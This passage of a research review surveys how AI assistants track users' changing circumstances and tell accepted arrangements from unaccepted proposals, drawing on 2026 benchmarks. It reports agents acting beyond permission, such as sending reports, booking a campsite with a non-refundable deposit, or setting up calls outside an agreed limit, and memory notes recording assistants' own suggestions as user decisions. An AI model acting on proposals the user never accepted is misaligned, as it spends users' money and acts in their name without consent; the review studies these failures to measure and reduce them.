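A later study, *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026), helps explain why unprompted action is difficult. GPT-5.5 checked draft answers to STALE's questions for outdated assumptions. It caught the old fact in 88% of drafts for recognition questions and 100% for false-premise questions, but only 38% for unprompted ones. For example, a list of weekend outings near Seattle assumes the user lives there without saying so. A checker that examines the draft's claims one by one would therefore find no false claim.

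Their remedy starts from the facts that have changed and asks whether the draft fits the current value of each. Before correcting an answer on this basis, the system checks that the old and new statements both appear in the user's history and that the new one is later. They tested it on drafts by Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model than those in the original study:

| Test | Drafts, direct | Drafts, propagated | After checking, direct | After checking, propagated |
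|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise | 61.5% | 29% | 80% | 63% |
| Resist premise | 21.5% | 12.5% | 80.5% | 62% |
| Act unprompted | 63.5% | 49% | 80.5% | 75.5% |

Overall, the score rose from 39.5% to 73.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 saw only short extracts from the chats, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the full history, so the first figure doesn't mean that Claude is worse. The extracts contained both the old and new statements only 58% of the time. Still, false premises remained the hardest test for the newer model.

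When nothing had changed, the full system still rewrote 80% of answers, mostly to ask the user to confirm something, and model judges considered most of these questions unnecessary. A version that only corrected outdated assumptions rewrote 3% and still scored 72.3% on STALE. An assistant that doubted every old fact would be tiresome to use, so Fan and colleagues include benchmark scenarios where the old answer is still right and dropping it counts as an error.

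Other recent results are harder to compare. *TRACE* (2026) reports that a Gemini model using the paper's memory method scored 90% and 91% on two groups that together contain 128 of STALE's 200 propagated conflicts. But one of the simpler methods it tested scored 70% and 78%, far above the 46% that Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged on propagated conflicts in the original study. The conditions in *TRACE* were therefore probably easier.

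Assistants can also fail to look for changes in public facts, even when they could find them if asked. In *BlindToChange* (2026), AI agents working at high effort could nearly always find out that someone had died when asked directly, with at least 96.5% accuracy in almost every set-up. They did worse when a task depended on the change but didn't mention it. For changes of office-holder, the median drop was 15 points at high effort, and typically about half of the failures happened because the agent didn't search at all. An agent can search the web for a new minister, but it usually has to learn of Aoife's move from her.

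### Keeping the past separate from the present

When a user states a change outright, keeping only the latest value works well. On one set of explicit updates, *TEPA* (2026) found that this rule gave 89% correct answers, compared with 58% for a memory that kept every value. But *StaleBench* (2026) points out that overwriting works only if the system can recognize that two statements describe the same fact. That isn't obvious from statements like "I live in Dublin" and "I need to set up electricity in Lisbon."

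Overwriting also deletes information that may still matter. An Irish tax return covers the previous calendar year, so for some time after her move Aoife may need answers based on where she used to live. In *A-TMA*, Shi, Tang and Tung (2026) use the term "ghost memory" for failures in which the model receives old and current facts with nothing to distinguish them. For example, a former address correctly answers "Where did I live before?" but should not be used for a delivery today.

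The A-TMA system adds labels to an existing memory system instead of deleting old facts. It marks facts as current or superseded, links each old fact to its replacement and records what changed. It then works out whether a question is about the present or the past, selects suitable evidence and passes the labels to the model that writes the answer.

The researchers tested this with 800 questions about ten user profiles. Adding A-TMA to Graphiti/Zep, a memory system that already records when facts change, raised accuracy on questions involving conflicting facts from 48% to 72%, but accuracy on the remaining questions fell slightly, from 57% to 55%. The gain on conflicting facts was five percentage points for A-Mem, which already did well, and 50 for InsideOut, which compresses conversations into a single profile and tends to lose old values. The model that wrote the answers had only 3 billion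 parameters, and a larger one might need the labels less.

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also found in *DynamicMem* that mixing old and new facts causes problems. They simulated 15 months of activity in 16 apps for ten invented users, whose possessions, habits and preferences changed with the seasons and life events. Every three simulated months, they tested whether memory systems could describe the user's current situation and act on it.

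Remembering facts that stayed true and adopting facts that had changed were separate abilities, and no system was best at both. A-Mem retained habits well but became much worse at adopting changed preferences, falling from 89% at the second test to 39% at the fifth. The researchers think it declined because it merges new statements into old notes. HippoRAG2, which stores new statements beside the old ones, averaged 68% on changed preferences, the best of the five systems. These results favour keeping separate records of past and present, as A-TMA does, over blending them into one summary.

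Acting on a habit was much harder than describing it. The systems scored 52–57% when a question named the habit, but only 5–10% when they had to recognise that it was relevant. In one case, the assistant was supposed to remind the user of their weekly budget review at 9:30, and the only clue was that it was 9:15 on a Sunday and the user had just poured coffee.

Xie and colleagues trace more than 93% of the failures to the evidence that memory supplied, not to the model that used it. This seems to contradict the diagnosis of LightMem, which often retrieved the new fact and still gave the wrong answer. The findings differ partly because the two studies classify errors differently. When a system retrieves both the right fact and a competing one and then answers wrongly, DynamicMem counts a memory failure, whereas Chao and colleagues count a failure to act on the new evidence. DynamicMem's evidence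 is also scattered across many app records, while each STALE scenario has one decisive message, which is probably easier to find.

Telling past from present also depends on what the system saved. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) found that many memory systems keep a fact's value but lose its source and the order of updates. A system needs the order to tell whether Dublin or Lisbon came later, and the source to tell whether the user ever accepted the fact.

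### How long should an assistant trust a fact?

Some facts stop being true without leaving any evidence. If Aoife moves and doesn't use the assistant for six months, no message conflicts with its note that she lives in Dublin. The assistant can judge the note only by its age and a rough estimate of how long such facts usually last.

Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, studied this with 909 simulated user histories, each covering about two to four years. They sorted facts into five classes:

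| Class | How long a fact stays valid | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, such as a profession | 90 to 3,650 days | Keep it for a long time |
| Routine | 2 to 21 days, but it keeps recurring | Trust it more with each repetition |
| Contested, such as a current project | Until the user revises it | Use the latest value |
| Transient, such as today's lunch | 1 to 10 days | Let it expire, even if nothing contradicts it |
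| One-off | 15 to 90 days | Keep it for a while |

A system had to give the right value while a fact was valid and answer "Unknown" after it expired. The researchers stored the facts in a small addition to the model's own weights, *B*, and gave each part of it a lifespan, τ. After Δt days without a new entry, the stored trace shrinks:

new *B* = *B* × exp(−Δt/τ)

With a τ of 100 days, 37% of the trace remains after 100 days and 14% after 200. A small controller sets τ and the storage strength for each fact. When the trace becomes too weak, the model should answer "Unknown".

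This system averaged 56% across the five classes, compared with 50% for a retrieval system with similar computing power and 65% for a version given the true lifespans. Systems using standard methods for preventing forgetting never answered "Unknown" after a fact had expired. However, the new system scored only 40% on stable facts, the class that would normally include a user's country. Facts shared storage space, so a later note about lunch could shorten the lifespan of a fact about a profession.

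Judging how long a fact will last seems to be a large part of the problem. When the researchers gave the true lifespans to a retrieval system using a 122-billion-parameter model, its score rose from 53% to 82%. A fact's content explained at most 36% of the variation in how stable facts were, because the same kind of fact can last for years for one user and weeks for another. A diplomat's address may change more often than a farmer's. However, a language model generated all of these histories, so the lifespans are based on its output rather than on records of real lives.

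*Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) instead sets a fact's lifespan by its category. The base weight of a fact about identity or relationships halves every 19 days, while that of a practical detail, such as a flight time, halves every four days. A deadline gains weight as it approaches and expires once it has passed. "Moved to London" replaces "lives in Istanbul", but "thinking about moving to London" leaves the Istanbul fact in place.

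These rates show why it is difficult to rely on age alone. Even with the longest half-life, a note Aoife made in March that she lives in Dublin would have less than a thousandth of its base weight by October, although she might well still live there. The system partly compensates by giving more weight to facts it uses often. In a test by Mullick and Tüzün, removing the categories did not significantly change how often the system found the right information, but the share of questions it answered with invented information doubled from 12% to 24%.

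## Can assistants tell what the user agreed to from what they merely proposed?

In the tests published so far, assistants usually can't tell what the user agreed to from what the assistant merely proposed. An assistant should act on a standing arrangement that the user has accepted, and ask first about one that the user ignored. In the main study of this ability, from October 2026, none of the 16 combinations of model and memory system did both in more than 23% of matched cases. Scores rose to between 36% and 56% for the two models tested with an explicit record of what the user had accepted.

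### How a suggestion becomes a decision

When Aoife asked what a limited company would cost and then changed the subject, she showed that she had understood the assistant's suggestion, but she didn't agree to it.

A model that can still read the whole exchange can check whether the user agreed to a proposal. A memory system shortens the exchange to a note such as "Aoife is setting up a limited company," which leaves out who suggested it and how she replied. If the assistant suggested it and she never agreed, the note was never true, unlike the outdated facts in STALE. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what AI agents do, points out that if a system saves a memory without its source, a later check can examine only the wording. Mistaking a proposal for an agreement matters more when the assistant can send messages or spend money.

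### Five versions of one conversation

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*, call the ability to keep these cases apart grounding awareness. They built 160 scenarios around ten invented users. In one, a user mentions an invitation from Marta, a friend from painting class. The assistant says it will accept, and that from now on it will accept any invitation for a time when the user is free. The conversation then continues in one of five ways:

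- accepted: the user tells the assistant to make that the default;
- ignored: the user asks how to get grass stains out of jeans;
- absent: the assistant never proposes the arrangement;
- revised: the user accepts, but in a later session tells the assistant to ask before replying;
- limited: the user accepts, but only for friends from painting class.

Months later, the user says that Kevin from work has invited them to birthday drinks and that their calendar is free. The assistant should accept the invitation at once in the first version and ask the user in the second. The proposal and the later request are the same in both, so knowing the user's tastes doesn't help the assistant decide whether to ask.

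The 800 test cases consist of five versions of each of 160 scenarios. The researchers spread the scenarios through histories of 18 sessions, covering roughly two to five months. When two people judged a sample, their decisions matched the intended answers 88% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether an agent may act without the user's agreement if it openly states its assumption.

### Why the score counts pairs

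The main score, sensitivity, treats the accepted and ignored versions of a scenario as a pair:

sensitivity = (1/n) Σ s(accepted) × s(ignored)

Here *n* is the number of pairs in which the two versions call for different actions, and *s* is 1 for a right action and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that always acts gets 1 × 0 = 0 on every pair, and one that always asks gets 0 × 1 = 0. Ordinary accuracy would give each of them 50%. An agent that chose at random between acting and asking would get both versions right a quarter of the time and score 25%.

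These are the sensitivity scores as percentages. The last four rows are memory systems that supply stored notes in place of the full history:

| What the agent could use | GPT-5.4-mini | Qwen3.8-Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | DeepSeek-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Full history | 9 | 14 | 3 | 7 |
| Mem0 | 9 | 13 | 3 | 7 |
| A-Mem | 3 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| MemOS | 9 | 11 | 3 | 23 |
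| LangMem | 10 | 23 | 6 | 19 |

Every score is lower than a coin flip would get, which suggests that the agents tended to act or to ask regardless of what the user had said. Without any history the two versions look identical, so the 4% and 10% in the first row presumably come from variation between runs. Giving the agents the full conversation raised scores by only three to seven points.

A second score, contextual selectivity, tests limited acceptance with the same pairing, using one request inside the limit and one outside it. With the full history, the agents scored between 5% and 43%. In one scenario, the user agreed to video "for calls with Leah only". All four agents correctly set up a video call with Leah, but three also set one up with the user's editor, Priya, including DeepSeek-Flash, which mentioned the restriction as it did so.

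The same memory systems do well on ordinary tests. With Qwen3.8-Flash, MemOS scored 75% on a test of updated facts and LangMem scored 75% on a test of changing preferences, but their sensitivity was 11% and 23%, respectively. On the ordinary tests, a system has to give the user's latest fact or preference, which it can find from the content of the notes, but that content is the same whether the user accepted a proposal or ignored it.

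All four models are small or inexpensive, so the results may understate what the strongest assistants can do. With the full history, letting DeepSeek-Flash reason step by step raised its sensitivity from 6% to 16%.

### Writing, retrieving and acting

A memory system can lose the user's answer when it writes a note or when it retrieves notes for a new request. The agent can also have the answer in front of it and act wrongly. Chen and colleagues sorted the errors by checking whether another model could still tell, at each stage, what the user had agreed to. The table shows the share of each system's errors, as percentages:

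| Type of error | Full history | Mem0 | A-Mem | MemOS | LangMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in writing | 0 | 28 | 5 | 12 | 46 |
| Lost in retrieval | 0 | 35 | 55 | 24 | 0 |
| Wrong action despite the evidence | 71 | 20 | 20 | 47 | 31 |
| Wrong action without the evidence | 18 | 17 | 20 | 17 | 23 |
| Unresolved | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

LangMem lost the most when writing notes to memory. In one history, the assistant suggested choosing audiobooks read by their authors, and the user replied by asking when their passport expired. LangMem saved the note "Prefers author-narrated audiobooks over celebrity-narrated editions". When the user later wanted another audiobook, all four agents followed this supposed preference without asking.

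A-Mem failed mainly at retrieval. Its stored notes preserved the user's answer in 94% of the matched pairs, but the notes it retrieved never did. A reply such as "Perfect, make that the default" doesn't mention invitations, so a search about invitations is unlikely to find it.

Agents with the full history mostly failed when choosing an action. In one case, the assistant had said it would send market reports to clients without approval, and the user had replied by asking about a basketball game. When the user later mentioned that a report was drafted, all four agents sent it. These categories show where the evidence was still available, but they don't prove what caused each error.

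Remembering more about its own proposals can make an assistant more likely to carry out ones the user ignored. When the researchers added the text of the assistant's proposals to Mem0's notes, Qwen3.8-Flash carried out 53% of the ignored ones, up from 26%. Adding whether the user had accepted each proposal lowered the figure to 29%. In one scenario, three agents using MemOS asked before booking a campsite with a $95 non-refundable deposit. When they also had the text of the ignored proposal, all three booked the campsite.

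Step-by-step reasoning helped DeepSeek-Flash much more when labels showed which proposals the user had accepted. With the labels, reasoning raised the model's sensitivity from 43% to 73%, compared with a rise from 4% to 7% when the test supplied only the proposals.

### From an ignored proposal to a user fact

The researchers also tested two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, which manage their own memories. Between 86% and 100% of the ignored proposals that these agents kept were stored as confirmed information or facts about the user. The agents didn't keep every proposal, however, and multiplying the two rates gives the share of all ignored proposals that ended up this way:

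| Agent and model | Ignored proposals kept | Share of those stored as fact | Share of all ignored proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes with Qwen3.8-Flash | 65% | 97% | 63% |
| OpenJarvis with Qwen3.8-Flash | 41% | 98% | 40% |
| Hermes with DeepSeek-Flash | 22% | 86% | 19% |
| OpenJarvis with DeepSeek-Flash | 29% | 100% | 29% |

Turning on memory made the agents more likely to act in general. With memory, Hermes with Qwen3.8-Flash carried out ignored proposals 14 percentage points more often, but asked for needless confirmation 24 points less often. It acted only 10 points more often on accepted proposals than on ignored ones. In the sample that people judged, the difference was 83 points.

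*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) suggests that stronger models write misleading notes too. The researchers combined seven sets of instructions for writing memories with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They gave each combination pairs of customer-service conversations containing the same claim. In one conversation the user stated the claim, and in the other it came from another source, such as a third-party report or the assistant's own suggestion.

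In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one note presented a claim from elsewhere as if the user had endorsed it. The other combination avoided this only because it saved none of those claims. On average, the systems left out 74% of the claims from elsewhere, saved 18% without the necessary qualification and saved 8% with it. Only one of the seven kinds of claim was an assistant's suggestion, so these averages mostly reflect claims from other sources.

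Instructions can make models much less likely to drop a claim's qualification. When Zhan and colleagues required the models to save a particular claim, 56% of the claims from elsewhere lost their qualification. When the instructions also said to preserve who had made the claim and whether the user had endorsed it, the figure fell to 10%. In a test of the whole process, labels assigned by another model cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero and barely changed how often the agent completed authorised tasks.

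Real memories may be more faithful than these tests imply, because the tests concentrate on difficult cases. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined 2,050 memories that ChatGPT had saved about study participants. GPT-4o classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing something the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the memories in the last two groups may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o didn't have access to. In one weakly supported case, a user asked ChatGPT to change someone's occupation to something more interesting. The saved memory listed the new job as creative director of a sustainable fashion brand, which the user's message hadn't mentioned.

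### A ledger of what the user accepted

Chen and colleagues' remedy, the Grounding Layer, works alongside an existing memory system and needs no further training. It has three parts:

1. After each session, a model updates a ledger of arrangements. Each entry records who proposed the arrangement, its status, any limits and the supporting dialogue. An assistant's proposal stays "pending" until the user accepts it.
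2. Before the agent does anything with outside effects, such as sending a message, the model finds the relevant entry. Fixed rules then allow the action, block it or require confirmation.
3. If the action passes, the system retrieves six related exchanges from the original conversation and checks for a proposal or revision that the ledger missed.

In Aoife's case, the ledger would list the company as a pending proposal from the assistant. The assistant could explain what a company costs to run, but it would have to ask her before registering one.

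The researchers tested the layer on DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash, with the full history and with each of the four memory systems. Sensitivity rose in all ten set-ups. With the full history, it rose from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 13% to 49% for Qwen3.8-Flash. The share of cases in which the agents acted without permission fell from 22–57% to 8–13%.

Some of this gain comes from checking the original conversation before acting, which doesn't require a ledger. With MemOS, DeepSeek-Flash's sensitivity was 27% with the checks alone and 44% with the ledger added. For Qwen3.8-Flash, the figures were 36% and 41%, a difference that could be due to chance. The layer's rules are also much like those the benchmark uses to mark answers, so it may help less where people disagree about what counts as permission. Even with such similar rules, the layer got both halves right in only about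 half of the pairs.

Other designs record the status in the note itself. In *HabitusMem*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write down each belief about a user, along with its evidence, its scope and whether it is still active. For example, a request for oat milk can be saved with the scope "this delivery only". The system did better than other memory systems on two tests of personalisation, but those tests weren't designed to compare accepted proposals with ignored ones.

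### What does silence mean?

People often go along with a proposal without saying yes. To see how common this is, Chen and colleagues examined 1,796 English conversations from WildChat. They looked for proposals about what the assistant itself would do next, leaving out advice for the user to follow, and found 395:

| User's response | Share of proposals |
|---|---|
| Implicit acceptance | 41.3% |
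| No uptake | 24.3% |
| Revision | 21.5% |
| Explicit acceptance | 7.3% |
| Rejection | 3.5% |
| Acceptance within limits | 2.0% |

Implicit acceptance means the user continued the proposed activity without agreeing in words. "No uptake" means the user neither acknowledged the proposal nor built on it. Models identified the proposals and sorted the responses, so the shares are approximate. Even so, an assistant that recognised only an explicit "yes" would miss most of the agreement in these chats.

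To test how agents respond, the researchers rewrote 40 scenarios. In one, the assistant offers to register the user for in-person sessions, and they changed the user's reply from "Yes, exactly. Always do that for me" to "Email me the schedule and the address." When a similar choice came up later, DeepSeek-Flash acted without asking in 43% of cases if the user had explicitly accepted the offer. The rate was 31% if the user had accepted implicitly, and also 31% if the user had not taken up the offer.

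Traum asks whether a remark would be just as relevant without the one before it, and the last two cases differ on this. The request for the schedule and address makes sense because the assistant has offered to register the user, while the question about grass stains would make just as much sense without an offer. By that test, the agent ignored a real difference in what the users had said.

That doesn't mean it should have acted more often after implicit acceptance. Someone who asks for the address has probably agreed to this registration, but not necessarily to every future one. An assistant could reasonably go ahead now and ask next time. Its clearer mistake was acting in 31% of cases after the user had given no sign of agreement.

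Memory systems also differed in how they treated implicitly accepted proposals and those that got no uptake. Of the proposals it kept, Mem0 turned 22% of the implicitly accepted ones into general preferences, compared with 10% of those with no uptake. LangMem did so for 79% and 77%, so an agent reading its notes had almost no way to tell the two apart.

### Misquoting the conversation

An assistant can also misstate what someone said while the original words are still in the chat. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (Bensen, 2026) describes two forms of this. In "utterance effacement", the assistant restates a user's message with a different meaning. In "genitive dissociation", it loses track of its own part in what it and the user produced together.

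In the first example, from a frustrating coding session, the user said that they would return to a software framework and unify the code some day, but needed to get out of a loop today. The assistant replied "Got it" and offered a plan with "no 'later we'll unify'". In Bensen's reading, the assistant treated a commitment the user had postponed as one they wanted to abandon. In the second example, a user editing a jointly written document asked whether "we" were sneaking material into the wrong section, and the assistant answered that "you've been sneaking" it in.

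Such errors are hard to repair because the assistant presents its version as already agreed. If it tells Aoife, "Since you've decided on a company, here are the forms", then to correct it she has to notice the claim, remember that she never decided, and reopen the subject. If she asks about the forms instead, her reply seems to confirm a decision she didn't make.

Bensen showed the coding exchange to models from 10 families, including Claude Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini Pro, in 40 sessions. In 16 sessions the model said at first that something had gone wrong, but it did not identify the reversed commitment in any of them. When questioned further, models found the relevant passages without explicit direction in 11 sessions and after being pointed to them in 21. In the other eight, they never fully found them.

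These two examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Both come from the author's own chats, the author alone judged the answers, and the wording of the prompts changed during the study. The coding example is also ambiguous, since "no 'later we'll unify'" could mean leaving that work out of today's plan. Models that called the reply successful may have read it that way.

A more controlled experiment points to a related weakness. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) gave six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families a series of word pairs. For some pairs, the model repeated the user's second word, and for others it made one up. After the whole series, it had to say where each word had come from.

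Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 76% of the user's words but only 38% of their own. Guessing would give 50%, so they tended to attribute their own words to the user. Telling the models whether each answer was right brought both figures to about 57%. Word pairs are much simpler than advice about a company, and these models are older than those most people now use. But an assistant with the same tendency would tend to mistake its own suggestions for the user's decisions.

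### How one suggestion becomes several notes

Memory can also make a single remark look like repeated evidence. Suppose the assistant saves a note about Aoife's company, retrieves it when she asks about insurance, and saves a summary of that chat which mentions the company again. After several chats there may be half a dozen notes, all based on one suggestion. If she then says she is staying self-employed, the assistant has to weigh that one correction against all of them.

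In *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this process with 190 questions and four memory systems. They stored an unrelated answer as an old claim, then either left it alone, retrieved it six times, or retrieved it six times and saved a new version each time. Next, they added a verified correction and ran 30 more searches without saving anything.

To measure how far the old claim dominated the search results, they calculated its echo density:

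ED = Σ(w × b × s) ÷ Σw

For each result, *b* is 1 if the result descends from the old claim and 0 if not, and *s* is its similarity in meaning to that claim. The weight *w* is 1/log₂(rank + 1), so higher-ranked results count more. In a list of three, the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5, which sum to 2.13. One exact copy of the claim in first place gives a density of 1 ÷ 2.13, or 0.47. Exact copies in the first two places give 1.63 ÷ 2.13, or 0.77, although they contain no more evidence than one.

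Retrieving the claim without saving it again left its density at about 0.4, the same as leaving it alone. Saving new versions raised the density to 0.93. After the correction, the density fell only to about 0.7, and it was still above 0.65 after the 30 searches. When DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote the answers, 20% to 23% of them repeated the old claim, depending on the memory system. None did when the system had stored the claim only once.

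The remedy groups all notes derived from the same source. It allows only one note from each group into the answer, excludes the old group once there is a verified correction, and tells the model to rely on verified evidence. This raised accuracy from 82.5% to 92.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 78.2% to 91.6% for Kimi K2.6. Part of the gain comes from a final step that can replace the model's draft with a short passage from the verified evidence.

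Li and colleagues created the repeated notes deliberately and labeled where each came from, so the study doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. When the correction was missing or unreliable, the remedy lowered accuracy from 38% to 21%, because the system withheld old notes and had nothing trustworthy to replace them.

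## How can situational tracking be measured?

A good test gives an assistant conversations that are identical except for one fact about the user, then checks whether its answers change when the fact matters and stay the same when it doesn't. Asking the assistant to repeat the fact is not enough, because it can remember that a user lives outside the United States and still give her the American deadline. The result also depends on who plays the user and who marks the answers, and researchers often use language models for both.

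### Why a recall question is not enough

An assistant that gives Aoife the wrong date may not know the Irish one. It may know the date but not use it even when she has just named her city, or it may have lost track of what she said. To tell these apart, researchers can ask separate questions, each in its own copy of the chat so that one can't serve as a reminder for another. Suppose they ask each question 100 times and get these invented results:

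| Ability | What the user writes | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the local fact | In a new chat: "When is a self-employed person's tax return due in Ireland?" | 100 |
| Choosing to use it | In a new chat: "I live in Dublin. When is my tax return due?" | 97 |
| Recalling what the user said | Nine turns after naming Dublin: "Where do I live?" | 99 |
| Acting on it unprompted | Nine turns after naming Dublin: "When is my tax return due?" | 70 |

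This assistant would score 99% on a test made up of recall questions, although it gets the tax deadline wrong 30% of the time. To answer the tax question, it has to work out that the user's country matters, whereas "Where do I live?" is a direct request for that fact. A harder version would be to request a calendar of the year's paperwork without mentioning tax.

Real systems show similar gaps. Chen and colleagues found that memory systems with good results on ordinary memory tests rarely acted correctly on what the user had agreed to.

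### Choosing the conversations

The simplest comparison uses two chats that differ in one word, such as "Dublin" in one and "Denver" in the other. The rest of the script has to suit both users, so it should avoid currencies and words like "cheque". Researchers also need to run each chat several times, since a model can answer the same messages differently from one run to the next.

The two situations must also have different right answers. Self-employed Australians who file their own returns normally have until 31 October, as in Ireland, so comparing Dublin with Sydney wouldn't show whether an assistant had confused the two countries. Mor-Lan and colleagues correct for such overlaps in their scoring, but a small test can leave those pairs out.

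A test should separately vary the number of turns, the amount of text and the changes of subject between a fact and the question that depends on it, because nine short turns about one subject are different from nine long ones about several. The assistant can also shorten this distance by repeating the fact. If it writes "since you're in Ireland" in its fifth reply, a question in the ninth turn comes only four turns after the last reminder. Researchers can prevent this by writing the assistant's earlier replies themselves, but that also stops the assistant from building on its own early guesses, a habit that Laban and colleagues think is a major cause of failure in long conversations. A thorough test therefore needs some chats with scripted replies and some with the assistant's own.

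Some chats should also contain distractors, details that point to another country without changing where the user lives, such as a client in Boston who pays Aoife in dollars. Others should contain a false premise, such as "Since my return is due on 15 April, should I start it in March?" The assistant should correct the date before giving advice. False-premise questions were the hardest for most of the models that Chao and colleagues tested on changes in a user's situation.

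Finally, a test needs control questions whose answers don't depend on the user's country, such as how to turn an invoice into a PDF. Without them, an assistant could score well by mentioning Ireland in every reply.

### A worked example

Suppose researchers write 100 chats and make three versions of each, for users in Dublin, Leeds and Denver. They ask when the user's tax return is due one, five and nine turns after the user names the city, for 900 answers in all. The right dates are 31 October for Dublin, 31 January for Leeds (for an online return) and 15 April for Denver. The assistant knows all three, and every wrong answer gives another country's date. These are its invented scores:

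| Turns since the user named the city | Dublin right | Leeds right | Denver right | Dublin and Denver both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 97 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | 85 | 88 | 100 | 85 |
| 9 | 70 | 76 | 99 | 69 |

The drift rate is the share of answers that give another country's date. After nine turns, it is

(30 + 24 + 1) ÷ 300 = 18%

The drift rate across all three distances is 87 ÷ 900, or about 10%, but it is 30% for Dublin users after nine turns. The rate also depends on the mix of users. If 80% of them lived in Denver and 10% in each of the other cities, the drift rate after nine turns would be only 6% with the same assistant.

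The paired score is the share of chats in which the assistant gets both the Dublin and Denver versions right. It follows the same principle as Chen and colleagues' sensitivity score. After nine turns, the paired score is 69%. The overuse rate is the share of replies to control questions that bring in the user's country for no reason.

Now compare this assistant, A, with three others after nine turns:

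| Assistant | Drift rate | Paired score | Overuse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: usually uses the right country | 18% | 69% | 3% |
| B: mentions the user's country in every reply | 2% | 96% | 100% |
| C: always asks for the country again | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| D: gives everyone the American date | 67% | 0% | 0% |

C is the best on drift rate alone, although it never gives anyone a date, and D looks perfect on overuse alone. B has the highest paired score, but it brings up Ireland when Aoife asks about PDFs. C and D have equally bad paired scores, even though C only wastes the user's time, while someone in Leeds who believed D would miss the January deadline.

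The paired score can also be low for reasons unrelated to tracking. An assistant that never learned the Irish date would score zero even if it always remembered Dublin, so the test should check knowledge of the date separately.

### What real conversations can show

In *Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog*, Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of whether mismatched assumptions matter to people with a real problem to solve, which scripted chats don't show. They used 200 two-person chats from a help channel for Ubuntu, a free operating system. Three computer science students marked conversational friction, the researchers' term for places where a mismatch in what the two people assumed they shared had disrupted the conversation. In one chat, a helper suggested trying a command, and the other person typed the word "try" as part of it and got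 an error.

The students also rated how much progress each chat made toward solving the problem. They found friction in 58% of the chats that made no progress, 55% of those that made some, and 51% of those that solved the problem. The paper describes the link between friction and success as significant, but only 52 chats made no progress and 59 solved the problem, so the gap of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

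In a closer study of 70 chats, requests for repair went unanswered 31% of the time in chats that made no progress and 23% of the time in the others. The samples were small, at 36 and 75 requests respectively, and a difficult problem could cause both friction and failure, so the study is weak evidence that mismatched assumptions made the chats fail.

GPT-4o was the best of the language models tested at finding the friction, but it found only 44% of the instances, and about a third of the passages it flagged were correct. The task was hard for people too. On a measure that combines these two kinds of accuracy, pairs of students scored between 44 and 66 out of 100 when their answers were compared with each other, while GPT-4o scored 34.

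GPT-4o tended to miss friction that came later in a chat, and it did worse when nobody had asked for a repair. In the chat about "try", it noticed that something had gone wrong but not that the person had misread the suggestion. The mistake in Aoife's chat would also be hard to detect, because it comes late and she has no reason to object to 15 April. Newer models may do better, but searching chat logs for complaints would still miss errors that users never noticed. To catch those, researchers would have to find chats in which users named their country and check the later answers against it.

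### Lost information in voice agents

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents for something close to drift. In its 213 scenarios, simulated callers contact an airline, a healthcare employer's personnel service or an IT help desk. One of the failures it defines is information loss, which occurs when an agent asks again for something the caller has already said, ignores a stated constraint, or fails to use a necessary value that it has looked up.

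GPT-5.2 reads the transcript and rates information loss from 1 to 3. A 3 means no problem, a 2 means a single lapse with little effect on the conversation, and a 1 means repeated lapses or a serious one. A broader score for how efficiently the conversation progressed combines this rating with ratings for unnecessary tool use, repetition and poor questions. A combined rating of 2 passes. Across 12 systems, 81% of conversations passed, but only 39% were free of all four problems.

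The definition is useful because it covers failing to act on a fact as well as forgetting it. The combined score is less useful for measuring drift. A single wrong deadline might count as a minor lapse because the conversation would carry on smoothly, although a separate accuracy measure might catch it.

Bogavelli and colleagues also ran each scenario five times, to compare how often an agent succeeded at least once with how often it would succeed every time. The difference can be large. If each Dublin chat in the worked example had a 70% chance of getting the right date after nine turns, the chance of at least one right answer in five runs would be

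1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8%

The chance of five right answers would be

0.7⁵ = 17%

Among the voice agents, the median difference between the two measures of accuracy was 44 percentage points.

GPT-5.2's ratings of conversation progress agreed with those of two linguists at least as well as the linguists agreed with each other. However, the linguists saw ratings and explanations from three models before giving their own. This helped them find problems in long transcripts but may have influenced their judgment.

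### Simulated users can make the test too easy

Simulated users can also make mistakes. When Bogavelli and colleagues checked four systems, they had to rerun 12% of the conversations, mostly because the simulated caller had not followed its instructions. A simulated user that does follow its instructions may still not behave like a real person.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 user simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded on 64% of the tasks with people and on up to 78% with simulated customers. The simulators were more cooperative and gave more information at once. For example, a simulator might open with a full name, an email address and an order number, while a person would just ask for help with a return. When GPT-4o played the customer,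 only 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

This is a serious problem for a test of drift, which depends on the user leaving something unsaid. A simulated Aoife who asked, "When is my Irish tax return due?" would get the right date even from an assistant that had lost track of where she lived.

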